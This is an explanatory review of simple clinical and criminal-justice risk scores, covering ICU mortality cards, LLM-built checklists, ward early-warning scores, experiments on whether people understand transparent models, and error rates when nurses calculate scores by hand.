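Intensive-care units already have several scores, so researchers can compare old cards, new cards and larger models on the same patients. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduces GroupFasterRisk, an extension of FasterRisk that lets users limit the number of measurements on a card separately from the number of cut-offs. Five age bands then count as one measurement, much as they count as one question in the method of Shiina and colleagues. Users can also require the risk to only rise or only fall as a measurement increases.

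The researchers fitted their cards to 30,238 patients in MIMIC III, a public database of intensive-care records, and tested them on eICU, a database from other hospitals. In the table, OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE are existing scores, and each GroupFasterRisk card is listed with its number of measurements.

| Model | Measurements | AUC in MIMIC III | AUC in eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
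| GroupFasterRisk-10 | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk-15 | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk-40 | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | could not be calculated | 0.871 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | could not be calculated | 0.873 |

The new card matched SAPS II using ten measurements, while SAPS II needs 17. Increasing the number of measurements from ten to 40 raised the AUC by 0.045 in MIMIC III but by only 0.020 in eICU. The longer card's advantage was less than half as large at other hospitals, so a test on data from the original source can overstate how much accuracy a short card loses.

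APACHE IVa had the highest AUC in eICU, but only 0.009 above the 40-measurement card and 0.014 above the 15-measurement one. The 40-measurement card scored slightly higher than APACHE IVa, 0.495 to 0.489, on the area under the curve that plots precision against the true positive rate, which gives more weight to the minority who die. APACHE IVa also has 142 inputs, so it is of little use to a hospital that doesn't record all of them. Zhu and colleagues could not calculate APACHE for MIMIC III because the database lacked the admission diagnoses it requires.

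The older scores were also badly out of date as measures of risk. In MIMIC III, SAPS II predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, whereas the new cards' predicted total was within about 1% of the actual number. The new cards had an advantage there because they were fitted to that database, but in eICU they remained close while SAPS II again predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred. SAPS II dates from 1993, and patients and treatment have changed since. Some of the improvement therefore comes from newer data rather than from a better way of choosing points.

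The advantage also varied with the illness. Among eICU patients with acute kidney failure, the 15-measurement card had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.781 for SAPS II. Among those with heart failure, SAPS II was slightly ahead, 0.770 to 0.766.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their cards with random forests, boosted trees and explainable boosting machines. The forests had the highest accuracy, but they used about a million parameters, compared with at most 82 for a GroupFasterRisk card. The paper calls the cards "on par" with black boxes, which is fair if it means that the gap in accuracy was small, not that there was none. Another experiment suggests that the choice of measurements matters for every kind of model. All five methods they trained, including random forests and XGBoost, did better with the measurements that GroupFasterRisk had chosen than with those used by OASIS.

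Not all of these cards are simple to use. The 15-measurement card gives up to 13 points for age alone, and a patient needs 67 points for a predicted risk of 50%. A nurse could add up the points, but would first have to find the right band for each measurement, and many of the measurements are the highest or lowest value over the previous 24 hours. In practice a computer would probably do the sum, and the card's benefit would be that staff could check it.

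### Checklists built by language models

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, which uses a language model to suggest yes-or-no rules for scorecards. A rule can combine measurements or track a change over time, such as a fall in lung function of at least 15% from the patient's best level in five years.

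The language model receives descriptions of the data and summary statistics, but no individual patient records. Ordinary software tests each suggested rule and discards those that predict poorly or largely duplicate another rule. A second language-model agent removes rules that make no medical sense. A third assembles a short checklist, the software tests it on held-out patients, and the agent revises it based on the results. Every rule on the finished checklist is worth one point.

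The researchers tested AgentScore on eight tasks from hospital databases. The table gives the average AUC.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists (unit weights, fixed list of features) | 0.62 |

A checklist with equal points therefore came within 0.01 of logistic regression on average, but the gap varied by task. AgentScore was 0.04 ahead of logistic regression for patients with atrial fibrillation and 0.05 behind for those with cancer or chronic lung disease. It beat all three of FasterRisk, RiskSLIM and Optimal Checklists on only three of the eight tasks. Its average is higher because it made large gains on a few tasks and did very badly on none.

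AgentScore could invent new features, while the other methods chose from a fixed list, so its lead over FasterRisk is not evidence that equal points are better than unequal ones. The lead fits the earlier finding that choosing good features often matters more than choosing the exact number of points. AgentScore's performance also depended on its software checks. When the researchers removed them and let the language model write a checklist freely, the average AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

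One example checklist predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It gives one point each for a large fall in lung function, lung function at or below 50% of the expected level, lung function at or below 30%, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two or more points mean high risk. Anyone with lung function at or below 30% gets two points from the overlapping thresholds, so the checklist flags almost everyone caught by doctors' existing rule of lung function below 30%. It also flags some people with milder loss and other warning signs. Because one measurement can count twice in this way, equal points need not mean equal weights.

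The researchers built a checklist from British data, and it had a higher AUC among Canadian patients than the existing guidelines did. But their main comparison includes no forest, boosted trees or kernel SVM, and they do not expect AgentScore to match black boxes consistently.

### Early warnings on hospital wards

Hospitals use early-warning scores to identify patients on ordinary wards who may soon need intensive care. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and a nurse can calculate it by hand. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from the electronic records company Epic. Epic has not published the details of the index's structure or training, according to *Predicting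 Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*.

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the northeastern United States. They counted patients as deteriorating if they died on a ward or moved straight from a ward to intensive care. The table gives each score's AUC for predicting deterioration within 24 hours.

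| Score | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | Boosted trees, commercial | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | Simple points | 0.831 |
| NEWS | Simple points | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Commercial | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial | 0.808 |
| MEWS (an older early-warning score) | Simple points | 0.757 |

The best black box beat NEWS by 0.066 and was ahead on all seven campuses. That gap is large compared with those on the prison records, where boosted trees led SLIM by more than this only for fatal violence, and by 0.02 or less for the other five outcomes. But NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, beat one complex commercial model, the Epic index, on all seven campuses and did as well overall as another, the Rothman Index.

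To show what an AUC gap of 0.066 means in practice, the next table converts the study's counts into results for 1,000 hospital stays. About 46 of these patients would deteriorate. A patient who sets off at least one alert but never deteriorates counts as a false alarm. The researchers matched the lower thresholds to a NEWS of 5 and the higher ones to a NEWS of 7.

| Threshold | Deteriorating patients caught | False alarms |
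|---|---|---|
| eCART, lower | 39 | 165 |
| NEWS, lower | 39 | 279 |
| Epic, lower | 38 | 297 |
| eCART, higher | 35 | 94 |
| NEWS, higher | 31 | 111 |
| Epic, higher | 25 | 80 |

At the lower threshold, eCART identified as many patients as NEWS with 114 fewer false alarms per 1,000 stays. At the higher threshold, it identified four more patients and raised 17 fewer false alarms. The extra false alarms from NEWS, the simple score, leave nurses less time for other patients and may lead them to ignore alerts. However, NEWS gave earlier warning at the lower threshold, with a median of 31 hours compared with 22 for eCART.

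Some of the gap has causes other than the restriction to adding points. eCART uses dozens of inputs that NEWS lacks, including trends and the worst values over the previous day. NEWS2, the updated version, leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Experts also chose the points for NEWS2 by judgment. A new scoring system fitted to hospital data, with a few well-chosen trends, might close part of the 0.066 gap. Edelson and colleagues didn't test one, so we can't say how much.

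At least one of the study's authors was affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and so had an interest in the result. The Epic and Rothman scores were also running in the hospitals at the time, whereas the researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from the records. If staff saw a high Epic score and prevented a patient's deterioration, the study would count a useful warning as a false alarm. The results were similar on campuses with and without mobile alerts, so this problem is less likely to explain the whole difference.

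Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier studies at other universities, and in two of them Epic's index appeared to outperform NEWS. The studies defined deterioration differently, and one counted calls to a rapid-response team as deterioration, though staff may have made those calls because they had seen a high Epic score. A hospital choosing between the two should therefore test both on its own patients.

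### What a review of 71 clinical studies found

Single comparisons can mislead, so researchers have also pooled them. In the best-known review, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) examined 71 medical studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods such as random forests, neural networks and SVMs. The review covers logistic regression with decimal coefficients rather than scoring systems, so it offers evidence on how much accuracy is lost by simply adding up the contributions of variables, but not on how much is lost by using only a few variables or restricting points to whole numbers.

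The 71 studies contained 282 comparisons. In the 145 with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no average advantage over logistic regression. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, it was ahead by an average of 0.34 on the log-odds scale, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Bias could arise, for example, if researchers tuned the machine-learning model carefully but gave logistic regression a worse set of features. The 2016 spam test had the reverse problem.

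The review's finding of no average advantage is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the low-bias comparisons ran from −0.18 to 0.18 on the same scale. For a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.75, that corresponds to a machine-learning AUC between 0.71 and 0.78. The review therefore can't rule out an advantage of 0.03, which is as large as most of the gaps on court and hospital records.

The review is also dated. It covers papers from 2016 and 2017, before tabular foundation models. Half of them had no more than about 1,250 patients, and small samples favor simple models. The careful half of its comparisons is best read as evidence that logistic regression with well-prepared features was hard to beat on small medical datasets.

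### Why waveforms and images are different

Every comparison above used structured records, in which each column has a fixed meaning. "Prior drug arrest" means the same thing for every prisoner, so it makes sense to give it a fixed number of points. A pixel or a single waveform reading has no fixed meaning. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, even though the picture shows the same thing.

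A small example shows why adding points fails on such data. Suppose a repeating signal has four moments in each cycle, with spikes at exactly two of them, and is dangerous only when the two spikes are adjacent. Because the signal repeats, the fourth moment is next to the first, so four patterns are dangerous and two are harmless. Each moment has a spike in half of the dangerous patterns and half of the harmless ones. Whatever points we give to the four moments, the average total is the same for both groups, so no threshold can separate them. An extra feature for "two spikes in a row" would separate them completely, but a person or an algorithm has to detect it first.

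Ustun and Rudin built a six-feature seizure score with Massachusetts General Hospital, which doctors know as 2HELPS2B. It gives 2 points for brief rhythmic discharges in a recording of brain activity and 1 point for each of five other items, including a previous seizure. A total of 0 means a risk below 5%, and a total of 3 means a risk of 50%. The recording is a long set of waveforms, which a specialist reads and reduces to a few yes-or-no answers before anyone adds points.

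The card's small shortfall against the 26-feature regression therefore measures only the performance lost after a specialist has done the difficult work of interpreting the recording. It does not show how the card compares with a neural network that reads the raw recording. The card has at least remained reasonably well calibrated on new patients. In 2020, Struck and colleagues tested it on 2,111 patients at six centers and found a calibration error of 4.0%, compared with 2.7% in the original data.

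A hospital could also use a neural network to detect the patterns and a scorecard to turn them into a risk estimate. Doctors could then check the scorecard's sum and look at the recording to see whether each pattern was there. They still couldn't follow how the network found the patterns, so only the last step would be transparent.

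## Experiments on whether people understand and use simple models better

Hospital staff who use a scoring system may need to work out its prediction, tell how the prediction would change if a fact about the patient changed, notice when it is badly wrong, and make better decisions with it. In experiments, people worked out a short model's predictions more accurately when they could see its formula. There is weaker evidence that simple models help people tell how a prediction would change. Seeing a simple formula did not improve decisions, and in three of four experiments it made people worse at noticing a large mistake. Most participants were members of the public, and almost none of the models used whole-number points, so the results apply to scoring systems only indirectly.

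### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues describe four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and its distance from the subway. One version of the model used only two of them:

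price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used all eight features, with the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area. Some participants saw the formula (the "clear" model) and others saw only its prediction (the "black box"). With one exception, the researchers used apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the groups received the same advice and only its presentation differed. The black box was a linear formula with its coefficients hidden, so these experiments test the effect of hiding a formula rather than making it more complex.

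The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 750 people and with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants in the first.

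The paper reports most results as test statistics. The next table converts them into approximate differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Clear two-feature model vs. the other three | 0.88 lower | 0.98 lower |
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Clear eight-feature model vs. the other three | 0.58 higher | 0.68 higher |
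| Distance between a person's estimate and the model's | Clear two-feature model vs. hidden eight-feature model | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| The same distance, for an apartment the model badly overpriced | Clear models vs. hidden models | 0.19 smaller | 0.34 smaller |

A difference of 0.88 is large. If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the clear two-feature model would guess its predictions more accurately than a randomly chosen person from the other groups about 73% of the time.

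### Working out a prediction

The clear two-feature model was the easiest to simulate, but the clear eight-feature model was harder to simulate than even the hidden ones. People who could see all eight coefficients could have calculated the answer, but many evidently didn't. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it came out the same way in both experiments. Showing people the formula helped only when the formula was short, which supports the case for sparsity. The coefficients were already round numbers, so the experiments did not test whether whole numbers are easier to use than decimals.

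People also seem to have learned the short formula. In a pilot study, participants who had used it began to estimate prices close to the model's before seeing its prediction, perhaps because they remembered how much a bathroom added to the price. A doctor who uses the same five-line scoring card every day might learn it the same way.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They analyzed the results of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had made an effort. Each model used two, three or five made-up features and gave a yes-or-no prediction. Participants first computed a prediction, then said what it would be after one input changed slightly.

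| Model | Computed the prediction correctly | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, about 27% of people worked out the logistic regression's prediction, compared with 54% for the tree. The difference between logistic regression and the neural network on this task was not statistically significant.

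These are poor results for a model that many researchers call interpretable, but the format was much harder to use than a scorecard. In one example, participants had to multiply −218 by 0.2 and −220 by −0.09, do the same for three more features, add the results and put the total into the logistic formula. The last step was unnecessary, because the formula gives more than 0.5 whenever the total is positive. A scorecard with yes-or-no features and whole-number points would have required only addition, so people would probably have done much better with it. Slack and colleagues did not test one, so we can't tell whether it would have matched the tree.

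People took longer on calculations that required more operations, and with decision trees they also made more mistakes. One input took 17 operations in a tree and another took 32, because the second followed a longer branch. The time it takes to use a tree therefore varies from case to case, whereas a card takes about the same time for everyone. Some people needed more than 30 minutes for the neural network.

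Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, compared interpretable models with black boxes on public-policy problems and did not find the interpretable ones more explainable. According to Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, the tasks included anticipating a model's output and naming its most important feature. The interpretable models were a linear regression and a decision tree, which Xuan and colleagues suggest may have overwhelmed people with information. This would fit the poor results for the clear eight-feature model.

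### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Two related studies measured what makes a list of if-then rules slow to use. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, recruited 600 people for six experiments and analyzed data from the 452 who passed the practice questions. Participants checked whether a meal or medicine followed from a set of rules about an imaginary alien, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and analyzed data from 367. The later study added two tasks, which were working out a recommendation and saying whether a changed fact would make it right or wrong.

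The table gives the extra time per answer. Each range covers the meal and medicine versions.

| Addition to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 seconds | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 1.3–1.7 seconds | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 4.6–8.4 seconds | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1–2.4 seconds | 0.9–1.9 seconds (not significant) |

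New concepts added the most time. For example, one set of rules defined "windy" as checking the news or coughing, then used "windy" in a later rule. People answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when the later rule spelled out the condition instead. Body mass index is a similar concept on a scoring card, because someone has to calculate it from height and weight. A doctor will know it well, but a patient checking the card may not. Counting lines therefore gives only a rough idea of how hard a card is to use.

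An extra line may also add more time on a scoring card, where people have to check every line, than in these rules, where they can look for the one that applies.

Neither study found that complexity had much effect on accuracy. Both told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, and both excluded people who failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits this way. They wanted to exclude people who were rushing to get paid, but they may also have excluded some who found the rules too difficult. The accuracy figures are therefore poor evidence of how well the general public would do.

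### Predicting the effect of a change

People also did better with simple models when Slack and colleagues changed an input. They were right 62% of the time with logistic regression and 77% with the tree, but they did not do significantly better than chance with the neural network. This is weaker evidence for simplicity than the apartment results, because the models differed in form as well as size. The layout also gave participants no blank spaces for recalculating, which made the neural network especially hard.

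People who can work out a model's prediction can't always say how it would change. In all six of Lage and colleagues' experiments, people answered questions about changes less accurately than they worked out recommendations, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer. The researchers estimated that someone who worked out 90% of recommendations correctly would answer between 62% and 86% of questions about changes correctly.

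These experiments used rules, where a new fact can change which rule applies. On a scoring card, a new fact only adds or removes a fixed number of points. People should find scoring cards easier, but none of these studies tested this.

### Noticing a mistake

The apartment experiments included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula prices it at $1,516,000, of which the bathrooms contribute $1,050,000. The most surprising result was that people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its price than people who saw a black box, even though seeing the formula might be expected to help them realize that the price is too high for a one-bedroom apartment. The effect was small. Judging by the paper's statistical tables, the average difference in the first experiment was about $37,000, while individual answers had a standard deviation of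 nearly $200,000.

The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000. In both experiments, the clear groups' estimates for it were farther from the true price than the black-box groups' estimates, but the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

A third experiment, with 1,000 people, found no such harm. This time participants priced all the apartments before they learned there was a model, and could then revise their estimates. The clear and black-box groups corrected the model's mistakes about equally well.

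Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that these results come from information overload, with the numbers in a clear model distracting people from the apartment itself. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those with a black box had guessed too low, which may have helped them by accident.

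The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload explanation. It used only the two-feature model and dropped the question about the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half the participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the clear group again stayed closer to the model's overly high prices, by about 0.37 standard deviations for one apartment and 0.35 for another. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the first apartment and was no longer significant for the second.

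Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as support for the overload explanation. But two coefficients are not much information, and in the first experiment people with the eight-feature model were not significantly worse at correcting this mistake than people with the two-feature one. Perhaps a price instead seems more reasonable once people can see how the model calculated it. A warning would help in either case, since it tells people that something is odd. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because the researchers did not measure what people looked at.

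Both remedies could work in a hospital. A nurse could record an impression of the patient before adding up the points, and software could flag unusual combinations of answers. A printed card can't give such warnings, so a hospital that relies on them loses some of the convenience of a paper score. The researchers also propose hiding the formula until someone asks for it, but they did not test this.

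Seeing the formula did help the researchers themselves find mistakes. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Rudin had a similar experience with the New York power grid, where reading models exposed errors in the data. These experiments suggest that transparency helps mainly when someone reads a model to look for faults, and less when someone uses it for one case after another.

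### Making better decisions

On ordinary apartments, people who had any version of the model made better estimates than people who had none, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. Three experiments compared people who had a clear two-feature model with people who had a hidden eight-feature one, and none found a significant difference in how closely the two groups followed the model. If transparency persuaded people to follow good advice, the group with the clear model should have followed it more closely.

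The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which equals 1 if a person changes their estimate to match the model's, 0.5 if they move halfway, and 0 if they keep their original estimate. Again, there was no significant difference between the two groups. Telling people that the advice came from a "human expert" instead of a model made no significant difference either.

In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the clear two-feature model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. The second experiment did not reproduce this difference. In both experiments, the group that saw the clear eight-feature model made the largest errors in estimating ordinary prices.

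A hospital therefore can't assume that staff will make up for a simple score's lower accuracy by using it more wisely. In these experiments, people benefited from having an accurate model, and showing them how it worked added no measurable benefit. However, the participants had little at stake, and none of the four experiments let them refuse to use the model, as a doctor who distrusts a black-box model may do.

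Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, studied a different decision, which of two models to trust. They showed 796 people pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb rentals in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the second was less accurate. A bar chart for each model showed the importance of one to 19 features. The number of features had no detectable effect on how often people picked the better model.

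This does not show that sparsity is useless, because hardly anyone could do the task. People were right 50.9% of the time with ridge regression and 54.2% with the lasso. With a "placebo" chart of random numbers, they were right 54.8% of the time, perhaps because some chose the model with the smaller displayed error. SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method, did best at 61.6%. If people can barely tell the models apart, changing the number of features shown is unlikely to help or hurt much. The finding also concerns only how many features the chart displayed, not how many the model used.

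### Short rules are not always more convincing

People may find a short model easy to use without believing it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports nearly 3,000 judgments by 390 people about which of two rules, usually one short and one long, seemed more plausible. In one pair, a mushroom was edible under the short rule if it smelled of anise, and under the long rule if it had broad gills, a stalk smooth above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

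Participants favored longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, with rank correlations between length and preference of 0.37 and 0.20, respectively. Length made no clear difference for the other two topics, films and traffic accidents.

Part of the preference for longer rules seems to come from misunderstanding "and". Every extra condition makes a rule apply to fewer cases, but people often find a more detailed description more believable. When the researchers added test questions to check that participants understood "and", the preference disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

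In another experiment, participants also saw how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered. They preferred rules with a higher success rate but paid no attention to the number of cases. One rule about films was right in 52% of 995 cases and another in 53% of 55 cases, so the second figure is much less certain. People reading a risk table could likewise trust an uncertain figure too much, such as the stroke rate for a CHADS2 score of 6.

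Fürnkranz and colleagues also review older studies, whose results conflict. Johan Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people using larger models gave more wrong answers, took longer and felt less confident. But when Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models, the students found larger ones easier to understand on a topic they knew something about, and smaller ones easier on a topic they didn't.

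The oldest example, and the closest to a scoring system, is from 1993, when Igor Kononenko reported that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a model that listed a weight for every attribute, grouped into evidence for and against the diagnosis. They seem to have liked the additive form but not the sparsity.

In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), 57 people, mostly students, rated a linear model with 14 features as harder to understand than a shorter model with a small black-box part. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked about plausibility instead, and a long model can be harder to understand but still seem more convincing.

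Preferences also vary between people. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) reports a survey in which participants, again mostly students, chose between a black box and a readable rule whose accuracy ranged from 25% lower to 5% higher. Younger participants chose the rule more often. The paper concludes that users should decide how much accuracy to give up, but in a hospital or court a mistake usually harms someone other than the user.

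Even a correct and readable explanation can mislead. Xuan and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for a logistic regression or a decision tree, and tested whether they understood what each explanation left out. People understood charts of feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary best, but were also most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Those who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognized its limits. A points card resembles a chart of feature importance, so it probably carries the same risk. For example, a patient might mistake the points for a risk factor for the benefit of removing it.

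### The missing experiment on whole-number points

No published experiment seems to have given professionals the same model with whole-number and decimal coefficients, or to have compared a points card with a decision tree. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) state as background, without testing it, that whole-number points are easier to interpret than decimals. They add that whole numbers alone do not make a score practical at the bedside, and that scores whose items are worth different numbers of points suit slower decisions or totals calculated by software.

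Recent work with professionals has studied their preferences rather than their performance. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), regulators stressed that models should be easy to understand, while clinicians cared more about overall performance and regulatory approval than about technical details. The clinicians also said that a post-hoc chart of each feature's influence would take too long to interpret in practice. In one example, the model was 97% confident in both a correct prediction and a false alarm, so displaying its confidence would do little to help users notice mistakes.

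How well people understand a scoring system may depend as much on the wording of its features as on its arithmetic. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) collected about 30 ratings of how understandable each feature was in two datasets. Average ratings ranged from 2.94 to 4.00 for medical features and from 3.52 to 4.52 for features about telephone customers. People may overstate how well they understand a term, and different people rated the two datasets, so comparing them is risky. But the averages for the medical features alone spanned more than a point, so one five-line scorecard could be much easier to understand than another.

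The missing experiment could be small. If whole numbers helped professionals work out predictions as much as the clear two-feature model helped the public, two groups of about 20 people each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect of about 0.35 standard deviations on noticing mistakes would take roughly 130 people in each group. Recruiting that many is easy on a website where participants earn $1 to $2.50 each, but much harder with doctors or judges.

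## Scoring systems in daily use: calculation errors, audits and revisions

Most people in the experiments above were new to the model they used, whereas nurses, court staff and doctors may use the same score for years. Their records show that staff often miscalculate scores by hand, usually making them too low, and that a computer prevents most of these errors. Even when a computer does the calculation, published points let outsiders check a result and let experts change a single line. None of these records has a comparison group that used a black box, so they can show how scoring systems go wrong and how people repair them, but not whether a black box would have served the same hospital or court better.

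### How often nurses get the total wrong

*'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton et al., 2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford. For each set, staff measured five vital signs, looked up the points for each on a chart, and added up the points. A total of 4 or more, or 3 points for any single sign, should have set off an alert. Of the 13,079 complete sets, 16.9% had the wrong points for a vital sign, the wrong total, or both.

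That figure makes the task look easier than it is, because more than half of the complete sets came from stable runs in which the patient's total stayed at 0. Staff got only 3.0% of those wrong, compared with about 35% of the other complete sets.

Staff scored written cases both on paper and with a handheld computer in three studies: *Calculating early warning scores* (Prytherch, Smith and colleagues, 2006), *Improving accuracy and efficiency of early warning scores in acute care* (2009), and *Accuracy and Efficiency of Recording Pediatric Early Warning Scores* (Sefton, Lane and colleagues, 2016), which used a score for children. *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores* (Dean, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) examined real records from a children's hospital before and after its software began calculating the score.

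| Study | Setting | Wrong or missing, by hand | Wrong or missing, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prytherch and colleagues | Exercise, 84 scores per method | 29% | 10% |
| *Improving accuracy and efficiency of early warning scores in acute care* | Exercise, 26 nurses | 42% | 4% |
| Sefton and colleagues | Exercise, 23 staff | 44% | 5% |
| Clifton and colleagues | Ward charts, complete sets only | 17% | not tested |
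| Dean and colleagues | Records of deteriorating children | 29% (scores too low) | 0% |

Hand-calculated scores were more often too low than too high. In the exercise by Sefton and colleagues, 25.2% of the paper scores were too low and 7.8% were too high. On the Oxford ward, staff recorded a score below the alert level for 515 (33%) of the 1,554 sets of vital signs that should have produced an alert. They also recorded 234 alerts that the vital signs did not justify. Staff measured these patients several times a day, so many of the missed alerts may only have caused a delay. But errors were especially common when a patient first became unstable. Staff made an error in 55.3% of the first sets after a run of zero scores.

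Addition was rarely the problem. Of the 2,212 complete sets with an error, 2,114 had the wrong points for at least one vital sign, where staff had wrongly converted a measurement such as pulse or breathing rate. In the other 98, less than 1% of all sets, staff found the right points but added them up wrongly. Small whole numbers do seem easy to add, as supporters of these scores say. A card made of yes-or-no facts might cause fewer mistakes, and Clifton and colleagues cite earlier research in which error rates depended on how complex the score was.

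### What is left when a computer does the sum

At the children's hospital, nurses had worked out the score in their heads and typed in the total later. After September 2015, they entered each component and the software added them up. The share of scores that were too low fell from 29% to 0%. This was nearly guaranteed, since the software calculates the score from the same vital signs that the auditors checked it against. The auditors could not identify scores that had been too high before the change, so the error rate by hand may have been above 29%. The typical delay before a score appeared in the record also fell, from 54 minutes to 20.

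It is harder to say whether children benefited. Emergencies outside intensive care, such as cardiac arrests, fell from 0.31 to 0.11 per 1,000 patient-days, but Dean and colleagues note that the hospital was running other projects to reduce them at the time. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose from 10.2 to 12.4 per 1,000 patient-days, which could mean that staff noticed trouble sooner or that more children became seriously ill.

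In the exercise by Sefton and colleagues, all six errors that remained with electronic scoring came from wrong entries, such as a mistake about whether the child needed oxygen. A short list of inputs therefore still helps when a computer calculates the score.

When software calculates the score, whole numbers lose their most obvious advantage, because software can multiply by 0.83 as easily as by 1. It can also run boosted trees. A nurse who doubts a total can still check it against a table, and can use the table when the computers are down. Dean and colleagues worried that nurses would stop understanding the score once they no longer calculated it. The hospital therefore kept the table of points in the electronic form, but the study did not measure whether anyone looked at it.

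In the earlier comparison of early-warning scores, Edelson and colleagues calculated NEWS from electronic records, so their result doesn't include errors from misreading a chart. A hospital that still uses paper should expect NEWS to perform worse. But the handheld computers in these studies calculated the same points as the paper charts, so the studies measure the errors caused by working by hand. A black box running on the same computer would avoid those errors too.

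### One wrong answer in a parole file

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery in which an employee of a car dealership died. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but in July 2016 the New York parole board turned him down, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". *Code of Silence*, a 2017 Washington Monthly article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, reports that Rodríguez found his evaluator had answered yes to question 19 of the COMPAS form, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

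Rodríguez could see the answer but not how much it affected his score, because the company that sells COMPAS treats the weights as a trade secret. He asked other prisoners for their results. One had the same answers except on question 19. Another was reassessed with only that answer changed from yes to no, and that man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

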